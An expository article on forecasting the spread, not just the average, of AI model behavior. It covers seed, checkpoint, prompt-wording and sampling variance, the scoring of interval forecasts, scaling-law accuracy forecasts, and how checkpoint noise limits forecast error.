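# Forecasting the spread of AI behavior rather than its average

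## What it means to forecast a spread

The spread of an AI model's behavior is how much outcomes differ when only chance, or some detail that should not matter, has changed. Two models trained the same way can behave differently, and a single model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when asked again. Most published figures about AI models don't show this spread because they are averages, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Researchers have worked for years on forecasting those averages before a model exists.

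A forecast of spread predicts, for example, how much the next ten models from one training recipe will differ, or how many of a million users will get a dangerous answer from a model that almost always refuses. Such forecasts matter for safety because harm tends to come from unusual training runs or answers, and an average carries little information about either.

Interest in the subject grew out of a finding about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT (trained each one further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged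 from 0% to 66.2%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. Ordinary testing cannot distinguish these models, so which one training returns depends on chance. The team trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. The correlations were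 weak, and every confidence interval included zero.

Those classifiers and McCoy's copies of BERT took fairly little compute to make. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the compute-heavy step, pretraining BERT from scratch 25 times, and tested how each model links pronouns to occupations. Accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of 62.6%, but the correlation between a model's gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending largely on the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues distinguished a single trained model from the procedure that produced it. Any forecast of spread has to do the same, because measuring one model supports few conclusions about the procedure.

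Fine-tuning runs can have nearly the same accuracy on an ordinary test and still disagree on individual questions. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on a set of yes-or-no questions five times, each with a different random seed. Accuracy stayed near 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, but two runs typically gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

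### Four sources of variation

Chance enters at four places between a training plan and the answer on a user's screen.

The training seed sets a model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order in which it meets its data. Developers then release one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in its training, but nearby checkpoints would have scored differently. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models on a set of science questions ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

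Prompt wording also affects accuracy. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions in four equivalent phrasings, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

The last source of variation is sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model take the most probable word every time, which should remove the variation but often doesn't. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models about compass directions up to 30 times and found no settings that made all six repeat their answers exactly. The one model they ran on their own computer did repeat its answers exactly. They suspect that the variation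 in the others comes from cloud services, which split the work across many processors in an unpredictable order.

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, shows how the sources add up. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Let Y be a score on a fixed benchmark, S the seed, C the checkpoint and W the wording. Write E for an average and Var for a variance, with a bar before whatever stays fixed. Then

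Var(Y) = Var(E(Y | S)) + E(Var(E(Y | S, C) | S)) + E(Var(E(Y | S, C, W) | S, C)) + E(Var(Y | S, C, W)).

The first term is the variance between training runs after averaging out everything else. The second is the variance between checkpoints of one run, the third is the variance between wordings for one checkpoint, and the last is the variance that remains when the same checkpoint answers the same prompts again. The wording term includes the interaction that arises when a wording helps some checkpoints and hurts others.

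Suppose, for example, that the four standard deviations are 1.0 points for the seed, 0.5 for the checkpoint, 0.7 for the wording and 1.5 for sampling. The variances add to 3.99, so the total standard deviation is 2.0 points. A benchmark four times as long would halve the sampling standard deviation to 0.75 but leave the others roughly unchanged, so the total would fall only to 1.5.

Conventional error bars leave out this floor. In simulations, Messing found that they miss the true value more often as the number of questions grows, because they shrink while the variance from prompts and graders stays the same. On a safety benchmark where other AI models judged the answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average, and prompt wording for under 0.5%. A forecaster who attributes the variance from judges to the model will mistake variation in the measurement for variation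 in the model's behavior.

The choice of test examples can also mislead. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias. When they allowed only for chance in the seeds, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by luck alone) was 0.005. It rose to 0.13 when they also allowed for chance in the test examples, so the apparent improvement was no longer statistically significant.

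The terms a forecast should include depend on its subject. A company that has already chosen its checkpoint faces variation from wording and sampling, while one planning its next training run faces all four sources.

When a single answer is graded right or wrong, the probability p of a right answer fixes the total variance at p(1 − p), whatever its sources. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and another has a 90% chance on one and a 10% chance on the other. A graded answer to a randomly chosen question has variance 0.25 for both models. All of the first model's variance comes from sampling, while 0.16 of the second's comes from the difference between the questions and 0.09 from sampling.

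The same contrast appears in *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, published in February 2026. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next.

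This arithmetic makes one kind of spread easy to forecast. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models on a question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. For two equally accurate models whose successes have correlation ρ, that variance is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so the finding implies that ρ is near one half. Anyone who knows the average can then calculate the error bar. On a programming benchmark of 164 problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 points.

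A forecast of spread is useful where this formula fails. The formula has no term for differences between training runs, and it understates the variation when results are overdispersed, meaning they vary more than independent trials with one fixed success rate would.

### Same average, different failures

Quantiles and tail rates supplement the mean and standard deviation by describing the bad end of a distribution. A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes falls below. If the 5% quantile of a model's scores is 70, one answer in twenty scores below 70. A tail rate is the probability of a rare outcome, such as a harmful answer.

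Three imaginary models each average 80 on a quality scale where a score of 60 or less counts as a failure. Models A and B have bell-shaped score distributions. Model C scores 81.25 on sixteen of every seventeen answers and 60 on the other.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5% quantile | 71.8 | 63.6 | 60 |
| Failures per million answers | 32 | 22,750 | 58,824 |

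Model B has twice the standard deviation of model A and fails about 700 times as often. Model C has the same mean and standard deviation as A but fails more than 1,800 times as often as A, because its outcomes are bimodal, meaning they cluster around two separate values. To work out the failure rate from a forecast of the standard deviation, you also need to know the shape of the distribution, which is often the hardest part to learn.

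### Scoring a forecast of spread

A forecaster can state a spread as an interval, for instance that nine runs in ten will score between 70 and 74. The obvious check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, which should be 90% for a 90% interval.

Coverage alone is too easy a test for a forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compared three ways of forecasting an artificial time series, each with 100,000 intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes. All three came within a tenth of a percentage point of that target, with average widths of 4.00, 5.45 and 3.79. The third method had the narrowest intervals on average, but they shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain. Gneiting and Raftery therefore penalize a forecast for the width of its interval and, much more heavily, for the distance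 by which an outcome falls outside it. The average penalties were 0.48, 0.79 and 0.52, so the first method did best. They want any forecast to be as narrow as possible while still covering outcomes at the stated rate.

For a single quantile the usual score is the pinball loss. If the forecast for the quantile at level α is q and the outcome is y, the loss is

α(y − q) when y is at least q, and (1 − α)(q − y) when y is below q.

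At the 95% level, the loss is 0.95 for an outcome one point above the forecast and 0.05 for an outcome one point below. The larger penalty for forecasting too low pushes the best forecast upward. If α is the level and F(q) is the probability of an outcome below q, then raising q changes the expected loss at the rate (1 − α)F(q) − α(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − α. The two risks balance when this rate is zero, which happens when q is the true α quantile.

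A score that does not match the quantity being forecast can rank a careless forecaster above a good one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three people forecasting it. A statistician knew the process and gave the true expected price each day, an optimist always answered 5, and a pessimist always answered 0.05. The statistician won easily under squared error, which suits forecasts of a mean. But the pessimist won under absolute error, with an average error of 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won under relative error. Gneiting also proved that some quantities have no matching score. One is the average of the outcomes beyond a given quantile, such as the average severity of the worst 1% of cases, which is a popular measure of risk in finance.

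Forecast errors for rare behaviors need to be measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries and the forecast was once in ten thousand. The absolute error is only about 0.0001, but the forecast is off by a factor of 100. The log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two rates, is 2. Absolute error is more informative for common outcomes, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both. Log error is infinite when the measured rate is zero, and it treats a forecast that is ten times too low the same as one that is ten times too high, although the low forecast is the more dangerous mistake.

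### Three tests of "more predictable"

Whether spread is easier to predict than an average depends on what counts as success. An error of one point is small for a mean of 80, but for a standard deviation of 1 it is as large as the value being predicted. Three tests allow a fairer comparison.

The baseline test compares a forecast's error with that of a simple rule. For an average, the rule might be that the next model will score the same as the last one; for a spread, it might be the p(1 − p) formula or the previous model's spread. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast worst-query risk, the highest probability that any one of many queries elicits a given harmful behavior. Their method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test. The simpler baseline transforms the probabilities for all the queries, fits a bell curve to them, and estimates the extreme from that curve.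 The average log error was 1.7 for their method, a factor of about 50, and 2.4 for the baseline, a factor of about 250. Their method passes the baseline test, but a typical error of a factor of 50 would still be worrying in a safety case.

In the transfer test, a forecaster fits a relation at small scale and checks whether it holds at large scale. A relation that holds only at the scale where it was fitted describes behavior at that scale but can't be used to forecast behavior at a larger one. Scale can mean the size of the model. Heineman and colleagues took an existing collection of models, trained on 25 different datasets, and checked how often comparing two small models correctly predicted which of two large ones was better. Scale can also mean the number of queries, as when a test of 900 queries is used to forecast behavior in a deployment of 90,000.

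The calibration test compares stated probabilities with what happens. Intervals should contain the outcome as often as the forecaster said they would, and errors should not fall mostly on one side. A forecast that minimizes expected absolute log error is a median, so it should be too low half of the time. The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues was too low in 34% of cases, and the rival bell-curve method was too low in 72%. Neither is well calibrated, but the bell-curve method's errors are mostly underestimates, which give false reassurance.

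### Why a spread needs more data than a mean

All three tests run into an obstacle before any forecasting begins, which is that someone has to measure the spread. Suppose that scores from n training runs follow a bell curve with true standard deviation σ, and that s is the standard deviation calculated from those runs. The quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² then follows a chi-squared distribution, whose variance is 2(n − 1). It follows that s² has a relative error of √(2/(n − 1)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the relative error of s is about

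1/√(2(n − 1)).

| Training runs | Relative error of s | 95% confidence interval for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | 35% | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 25 | 14% | 0.78s to 1.4s |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84s to 1.2s |

Estimating the mean takes far fewer runs than estimating the spread. If runs average 80 with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs estimate the mean with a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is under 1% of its value. With the same three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half the measured figure to six times as large.

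This uncertainty widens forecasts. Blackwell and colleagues use a textbook formula for the range in which the average of n′ future runs should fall. The range is the mean of n past runs plus or minus t × s × √(1/n + 1/n′), where the multiplier t is larger when n is small. For one further run at 95% confidence, the range is the mean ± 5.0s with three past runs and ± 2.4s with ten. A tolerance bound, which has to hold for most future runs at once, is even wider.

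Spread is easier to estimate from a few draws when the distribution is a bell curve. Ten draws from model C above have a 55% chance of containing no failures, in which case the calculated standard deviation is zero.

The resources needed for another observation differ greatly between the four sources. Sampling another answer takes almost no computation. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs runs took 4.5 days on 16 specialized chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Researchers have therefore measured spread between training runs less than the other three kinds.

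Test noise inflates the measured spread between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation between runs on the test set was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for the limited number of test examples reduced these estimates to 0.21 and 2.08. For the smaller model, over 90% of the measured variance between runs came from the limited number of test examples.

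Checking a forecast has the same problem. Suppose someone forecasts a between-run standard deviation of 1.0 points and is exactly right. A laboratory that checks this with three runs will typically measure a value about half a point away and record a large error. This makes averages look more predictable than spreads, even if the forecasts are equally good. To tell a poor forecast from a noisy check, the laboratory has to work out how large an error the small number of runs alone would produce, and attribute only the excess to the forecast.

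## How well average scores are forecast, and how checkpoint noise limits them

Developers forecast a model's average score by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their results and extending the curve to the size they plan to build. The best recent forecasts of this kind miss by a few percentage points, and any forecast of spread has to compare well with them. Part of their error comes from random variation in the large model's own score, which no forecast of an average can remove.

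### From compute to a score

The usual method starts with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word). Developers record the loss of each small model, often on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Heineman and colleagues fit these losses with the formula

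L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the small models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND, so the formula predicts the loss for any compute budget once the developer has chosen how to divide that budget between model size and data.

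An S-shaped curve then converts loss to accuracy:

U(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The accuracy of a very poor model is b, the highest possible accuracy is b + a, and L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them. The constant k is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls. To forecast the large model's accuracy, the developer puts its N and D into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

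Loss follows its trend closely. In *Skaling* (2026), a new formula fitted to low-compute training runs predicted the loss of 112 high-compute runs with an average error of 0.60%. The formula above had an error 3.9 times as large, which is still only about 2.3%.

Converting loss to accuracy is harder because the S-curve can magnify a small error in the loss. At the curve's midpoint, a loss error of ε changes the accuracy by about a|k|ε/4. If a is 0.75 and k is −8, a loss error of 0.02 shifts the accuracy forecast by 3 percentage points. Near the top or bottom of the curve, the same error has almost no effect.

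A forecast of the average score also depends on how difficulty varies from question to question. A model with losses of 0.1 and 2.1 on the right answers to two questions gives them probabilities of 90% and 12%, an average of 51%. A model with a loss of 1.1 on both has the same average loss but gives each right answer a probability of only 33%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, dealt with this by grouping questions whose success rates rose in the same way from one small model to the next. To measure those rates, they had eight small models attempt every question 100 times. They fitted a separate curve to each group, set aside groups with no usable trend, and used the rest to estimate a 70-billion-parameter model's score on the whole benchmark.

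### How large the errors are

Accuracy can be predicted from compute without predicting loss first. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) related compute C to accuracy Q with the formula −log Q = A/C^α, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tried methods that predict loss first, and found larger errors. They think that errors in the predicted loss grow when it is converted to accuracy.

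Forecasts can also be made within a single training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a seven-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The forecast used measures of how well the model predicted the text of a worked solution, such as how often the next token was among its top five guesses, rather than loss on general text. Such measures may show progress early, since a model may be able to predict the steps of a solution before it can solve the problem itself.

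On hard benchmarks, small models score near zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) created a trend by giving the models hints. In one version they showed the model the start of a correct solution, and in another the whole solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more. They fitted one S-curve for accuracy as a function of compute and hint level, then used it to predict the large model's accuracy without hints. A third version, in which a stronger model influences each word of the answer, forecast a GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low.

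The table compares the new methods with the older ones that each team tested. All errors are in percentage points.

| Source | What was forecast | Error | Error of older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A 70-billion-parameter model on 8 benchmarks | 1.6 | 5.3 (through loss) |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Models with up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 | 4.4 to 4.7 (through loss) |
| Patel and colleagues | A later point in one run, on 10 benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 (from loss), 5.5 (from compute) |
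| van Adrichem and colleagues | The largest models of several families on 3 mathematics and expert-level benchmarks | 4.3 (median) | 21 (median) |

We can't rank the four methods from these figures, because the targets differ in difficulty and in how far the forecasts extrapolate. But the figures show that an error of 2 to 4 points is now realistic when the large model closely resembles the small ones. Forecasts are less accurate when the models are less alike. When Xu and colleagues reused their question groups for a model with a different design, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the average error doubled to 3.1 points and the largest error was 8.1 points.

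### Where the trends break down

Many benchmarks have no simple trend to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related accuracy to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

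The same task could also show different trends in two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in one collection of models and an irregular one in another, where the researchers had offered fewer answer choices and made other changes. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages also reversed which of two training datasets seemed better for a question-answering task.

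The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves, not a success rate for forecasting in general. For instance, a straight line can't predict a sudden jump, but hints can show that one is approaching. The finding does mean that forecasters have to check each benchmark for a trend rather than assuming one.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, traced part of the problem to insufficient tuning of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. The researchers trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many combinations of these settings. They could not fit a reliable loss trend when they kept the best of only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but the trend was accurate with 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, so a short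 search leaves some of them far from their best performance.

Long extrapolations were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the trend to several independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the samples gave very different estimates of E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale.

Trends also vary between groups of models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with a mixed model, a regression that estimates an average trend together with how much the trend varies between groups. The trend was the gain in score for each tenfold increase in parameters, and the groups were benchmarks, model designs, contributors and kinds of post-training. If β is the average slope and σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances of the slope between groups, their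 measure of stability is

β²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = 1.12.

The square root of 1.12 is 1.06, so the average slope is barely larger than the standard deviation of the slopes. If slopes follow a bell curve, about one in seven combinations of benchmark, design and contributor would have a negative slope, meaning that larger models score lower. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the slope variance, the largest share, and differences between contributors accounted for 17%.

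The ratio describes existing models that many people trained in different ways, and is not a forecast error. A developer who keeps one recipe and changes only its scale avoids much of this variation. Hardy and colleagues found a far more stable trend in what the six benchmarks have in common. They estimated a general ability score for each model, and the reliability of that score's slope was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for raw scores, which is equivalent to the ratio of 1.12.

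The research group Epoch AI uses a composite measure for the same reason. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, and in September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The models of November 2026 beat that trend. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous record of 169, and it later found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. Judging how surprising that jump is requires knowing the spread of earlier records around the trend line. The trend also follows the best model that anyone has released, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much two runs of one recipe will differ.

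### Measuring signal and noise

Chance variation at the end of training is easier to measure than variation between runs. Heineman and colleagues used it to work out which benchmarks allow reliable predictions from small models. Their definition of noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last n checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores:

noise = √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²/(n − 1)) / m̄,

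where mᵢ is the score of checkpoint i and m̄ is the average. Their definition of signal is the largest difference between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score of all the models. A benchmark with high signal separates good models from bad ones, and one with low noise gives nearly the same score at neighboring checkpoints.

Two benchmarks with similar signal can differ in usefulness if one is noisier. In one comparison, CommonsenseQA had a signal of 0.056 and noise of 0.010, while MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, had a signal of 0.054 and noise of 0.004. The gap between the best and worst models was therefore about 6 times the noise on CommonsenseQA and 14 times the noise on MMLU.

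This signal-to-noise ratio helped explain how often small-model comparisons correctly predicted which large model was better. Across benchmarks, a straight-line relation with the ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in that success rate (R² = 0.626). Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors.

Checkpoint noise is measured within a single training run, so it might be only weakly related to differences between runs. To test this, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten differing only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of their training data. They averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints to smooth out short-term fluctuations, then calculated the standard deviation across the ten runs in each group.

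Benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also had large differences between runs. Checkpoint noise had an R² of 0.82 with the variation from starting weights and 0.86 with the variation from data order. Measuring checkpoint noise requires no extra training, so a developer with only one run can still find out which benchmarks are likely to vary most between runs.

### Why noise puts a floor under forecast error

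A forecast can miss because its formula is wrong, because chance affected the small models, or because chance affected the large one. If the chance effects are independent,

expected squared error = bias² + variance of the forecast + variance of the target.

Bias is the average error that a wrong formula would cause over many repetitions. A better formula reduces bias, and using more small models reduces the variance of the forecast, but neither changes the variance of the target. When the target is the score of one checkpoint, its variance includes checkpoint noise.

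The size of each part is easy to calculate for a straight line. Imagine five small models whose compute budgets are evenly spaced, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Each score has a chance standard deviation σ of 1 point, and the target has a budget of 10^22. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, x̄ is its average over the n small models and x* is its value for the target, the variance of the forecast is

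σ²(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 1/5 + 3²/2.5 = 3.8.

The forecast alone has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly twice that of a single small model's score, because the target lies so far from the data. If the target's score also varies by 1 point, the typical error is √4.8, or 2.2 points. Training every small model ten times would reduce the error to 1.2 points and a hundred times to 1.02, but no number of repeats could reduce it below 1.

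Checkpoint noise sets a minimum for the typical forecast error, though a single forecast can be closer by luck. If the target's score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a perfect forecast of its mean still misses the score by about 0.8σ on average. When outcomes are bimodal, even a perfect forecast of the mean may be a score that hardly any run gets.

Heineman and colleagues looked for this effect in forecasts of a model with 13 billion parameters. They fitted loss and accuracy curves to much smaller models on 30 tasks, and measured noise over the last 30 checkpoints of the large model. Tasks with more checkpoint noise tended to have larger forecast errors, with an R² of 0.426. Checkpoint noise therefore left more than half of the variation in error unexplained, which is consistent with noise setting a minimum error and poor formulas adding to it.

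Checkpoint noise also affects how much to trust an accurate forecast. Four of the tasks had similar forecast errors, around 2% to 3% of the true score. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, the noise was 5.6% of the average score, so an error that small was partly luck, and another checkpoint could easily have produced a larger one. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the noise was only 0.2%, and the forecast error was more than ten times that, so chance variation between checkpoints cannot explain it.

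The same caution applies to other results based on one target. When Patel and colleagues tested the older compute-based method on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its error was less than a tenth of a point, while their own method missed by 6.9 points. Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise of 2.5% of the average score on OpenBookQA for an earlier model of the same size from the same developer. A near-perfect forecast on a benchmark this noisy is weak evidence that the method is good.

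Averaging several checkpoints reduces the noise that limits forecasts. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging k checkpoints divides their standard deviation by √k. Heineman and colleagues averaged the final checkpoints of the small models before fitting their curves, and measured performance by the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy. The forecast error fell on 20 of 30 tasks. It fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

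Both versions of this test used the target's average score across checkpoints, so the gain came from less noise in the fitted data. Averaging the target's scores makes a forecast look better without making any one checkpoint more predictable, so a company that releases a single checkpoint still faces all of that checkpoint's noise. Averaging checkpoints also leaves most of the difference between runs in place, because a run with unlucky starting weights may score low at every checkpoint near the end.

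### From a correlation to a forecast of spread

The 20 retrained models all had one billion parameters, and the high R² values come from comparing benchmarks with one another at that size. The correlation helps a developer predict that a benchmark with noisy checkpoints will also vary more between runs than a stable one, but not how either kind of variation changes when the model becomes ten times larger.

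A correlation also doesn't show how large the between-run standard deviation is relative to checkpoint noise. R² would be 1 if the standard deviation were exactly twice the noise on every benchmark, and also if the two were equal on every benchmark. A forecaster needs to know this ratio and show that it stays the same at larger scale. Each between-run standard deviation is also imprecise because it is estimated from only ten runs.

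Part of the correlation may come from test noise, which is larger on benchmarks with few questions. This noise inflates both measures, so it would raise R² even if the models' underlying stability contributed nothing to the correlation.

Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in OLMo 2 open models of several sizes. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score.

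| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday events) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

A simple baseline assumes that checkpoint noise stays the same from 13 to 32 billion parameters. This works for HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, but it gives half the true noise for MMLU and about twice the true noise for BoolQ. The changes on those two benchmarks are probably real, because with 30 independent checkpoints at each size, the sampling error in the ratio of two standard deviations would be only about 19%. However, neighboring checkpoints may be similar enough to make the estimates less precise.

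Checkpoint noise on GSM8K declines steadily as models get larger, a trend that could be extrapolated. Some of the decline reflects higher scores rather than smaller fluctuations, because the measure divides by the average score and larger models solve more of the problems. On MMLU, checkpoint noise shows no trend across the four sizes. It doubled or halved from one model to the next, even though the average score can be forecast to within a few points.

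### Forecasts of mean and spread on the same models

None of these studies evaluates forecasts of both the average and the spread on the same models. Most treat spread as a nuisance to remove before fitting. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing because those scores varied more. They list calibrated prediction intervals as future work.

The experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues nearly provide the data needed for a comparison. They used models at twelve compute budgets, with three training seeds at each of the lower eleven, but averaged the three scores before fitting their curves, which discarded information about spread. Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, but if the spread were the same at all eleven budgets, pooling them would estimate it to within about 15%. The estimate would be less precise if the spread changed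 with scale. The largest budget has only one model, so a forecast of the spread there could not be checked.

A fair comparison would repeat the largest run several times and then score both forecasts against simple baselines. Few developers could afford to repeat runs at the scale of current frontier models, but models of a few hundred million parameters would be cheap enough for a first test.

The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues is the closest existing attempt to forecast spread. They modeled both the best loss at each size and the distribution of losses across hyperparameter settings. The distribution narrowed as models grew. The share of settings within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The best loss followed a formula that extrapolated well to a model twice as large as any used to fit or validate it. They also tried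 many formulas for how loss depends on the settings across sizes, but had no consistent success, and a statistical model that ignored any change with scale was already hard to beat.

This spread comes from choices that a developer controls, so it may behave differently from the variation between seeds. Still, only the general direction of the distribution was predictable in these experiments, even though the best result could be forecast accurately.

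## How much training runs differ when only the seed changes

Average loss follows a smooth formula as models grow, and the spread between seeds would be much easier to forecast if it did too. One candidate formula from theory is that the variance of a network's predictions across random starting weights is inversely proportional to its width, the number of neurons in each layer. Larger language models trained with different seeds tend to resemble one another more than smaller ones do, but the measured decline in spread is irregular, and one or two bad runs can outweigh it.

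### What theory predicts for wider networks

A network's output is the sum of small contributions from many neurons. Their starting weights are random, and the resulting random variation in their contributions tends to cancel out as the network gets wider. If the output were the average of N independent contributions, each with variance v, its variance would be v/N.

Training breaks this independence, because every neuron adjusts to the errors of the whole network. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, showed that the variance still falls as 1/N. They describe a training run by a list q of summary quantities, which includes the network's predictions and measures of how similarly it represents each pair of examples. Across random starting weights, the probability of a given q is proportional to e^(N·S(q)), where the function S does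 not depend on the width. As N grows, this distribution narrows around a single value q∞. Close to q∞ a quadratic approximates S well, so q roughly follows a bell curve with covariance

Cov(q) = Σ/N + terms of order 1/N², where Σ = −(∇²S(q∞))⁻¹.

Here ∇²S is the matrix of second derivatives of S. Since the predictions are part of q, each has a variance of about v/N, where the constant v depends on the task and the training.

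Doubling the width therefore halves the variance of a prediction and cuts its standard deviation by 29%. Halving the standard deviation requires four times the width. At a fixed depth, that means about 16 times as many parameters, because the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width.

By a rough calculation, the spread in accuracy across runs should shrink more slowly as N grows. A small fluctuation changes a model's answer only when two options are nearly tied. If s is the standard deviation of a prediction, the answers that could change are those where the top two options are within about s of each other, so the share of questions on which two runs disagree is proportional to s. If answers change independently across questions, the variance of accuracy on a given test is proportional to that share, and the standard deviation of accuracy is proportional to √s, or N^(−1/4).

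| Quantity, relative to the original network | Width doubled | Width quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (fixed depth) | 4 | 16 |
| Variance of a prediction | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of a prediction | 0.71 | 0.50 |
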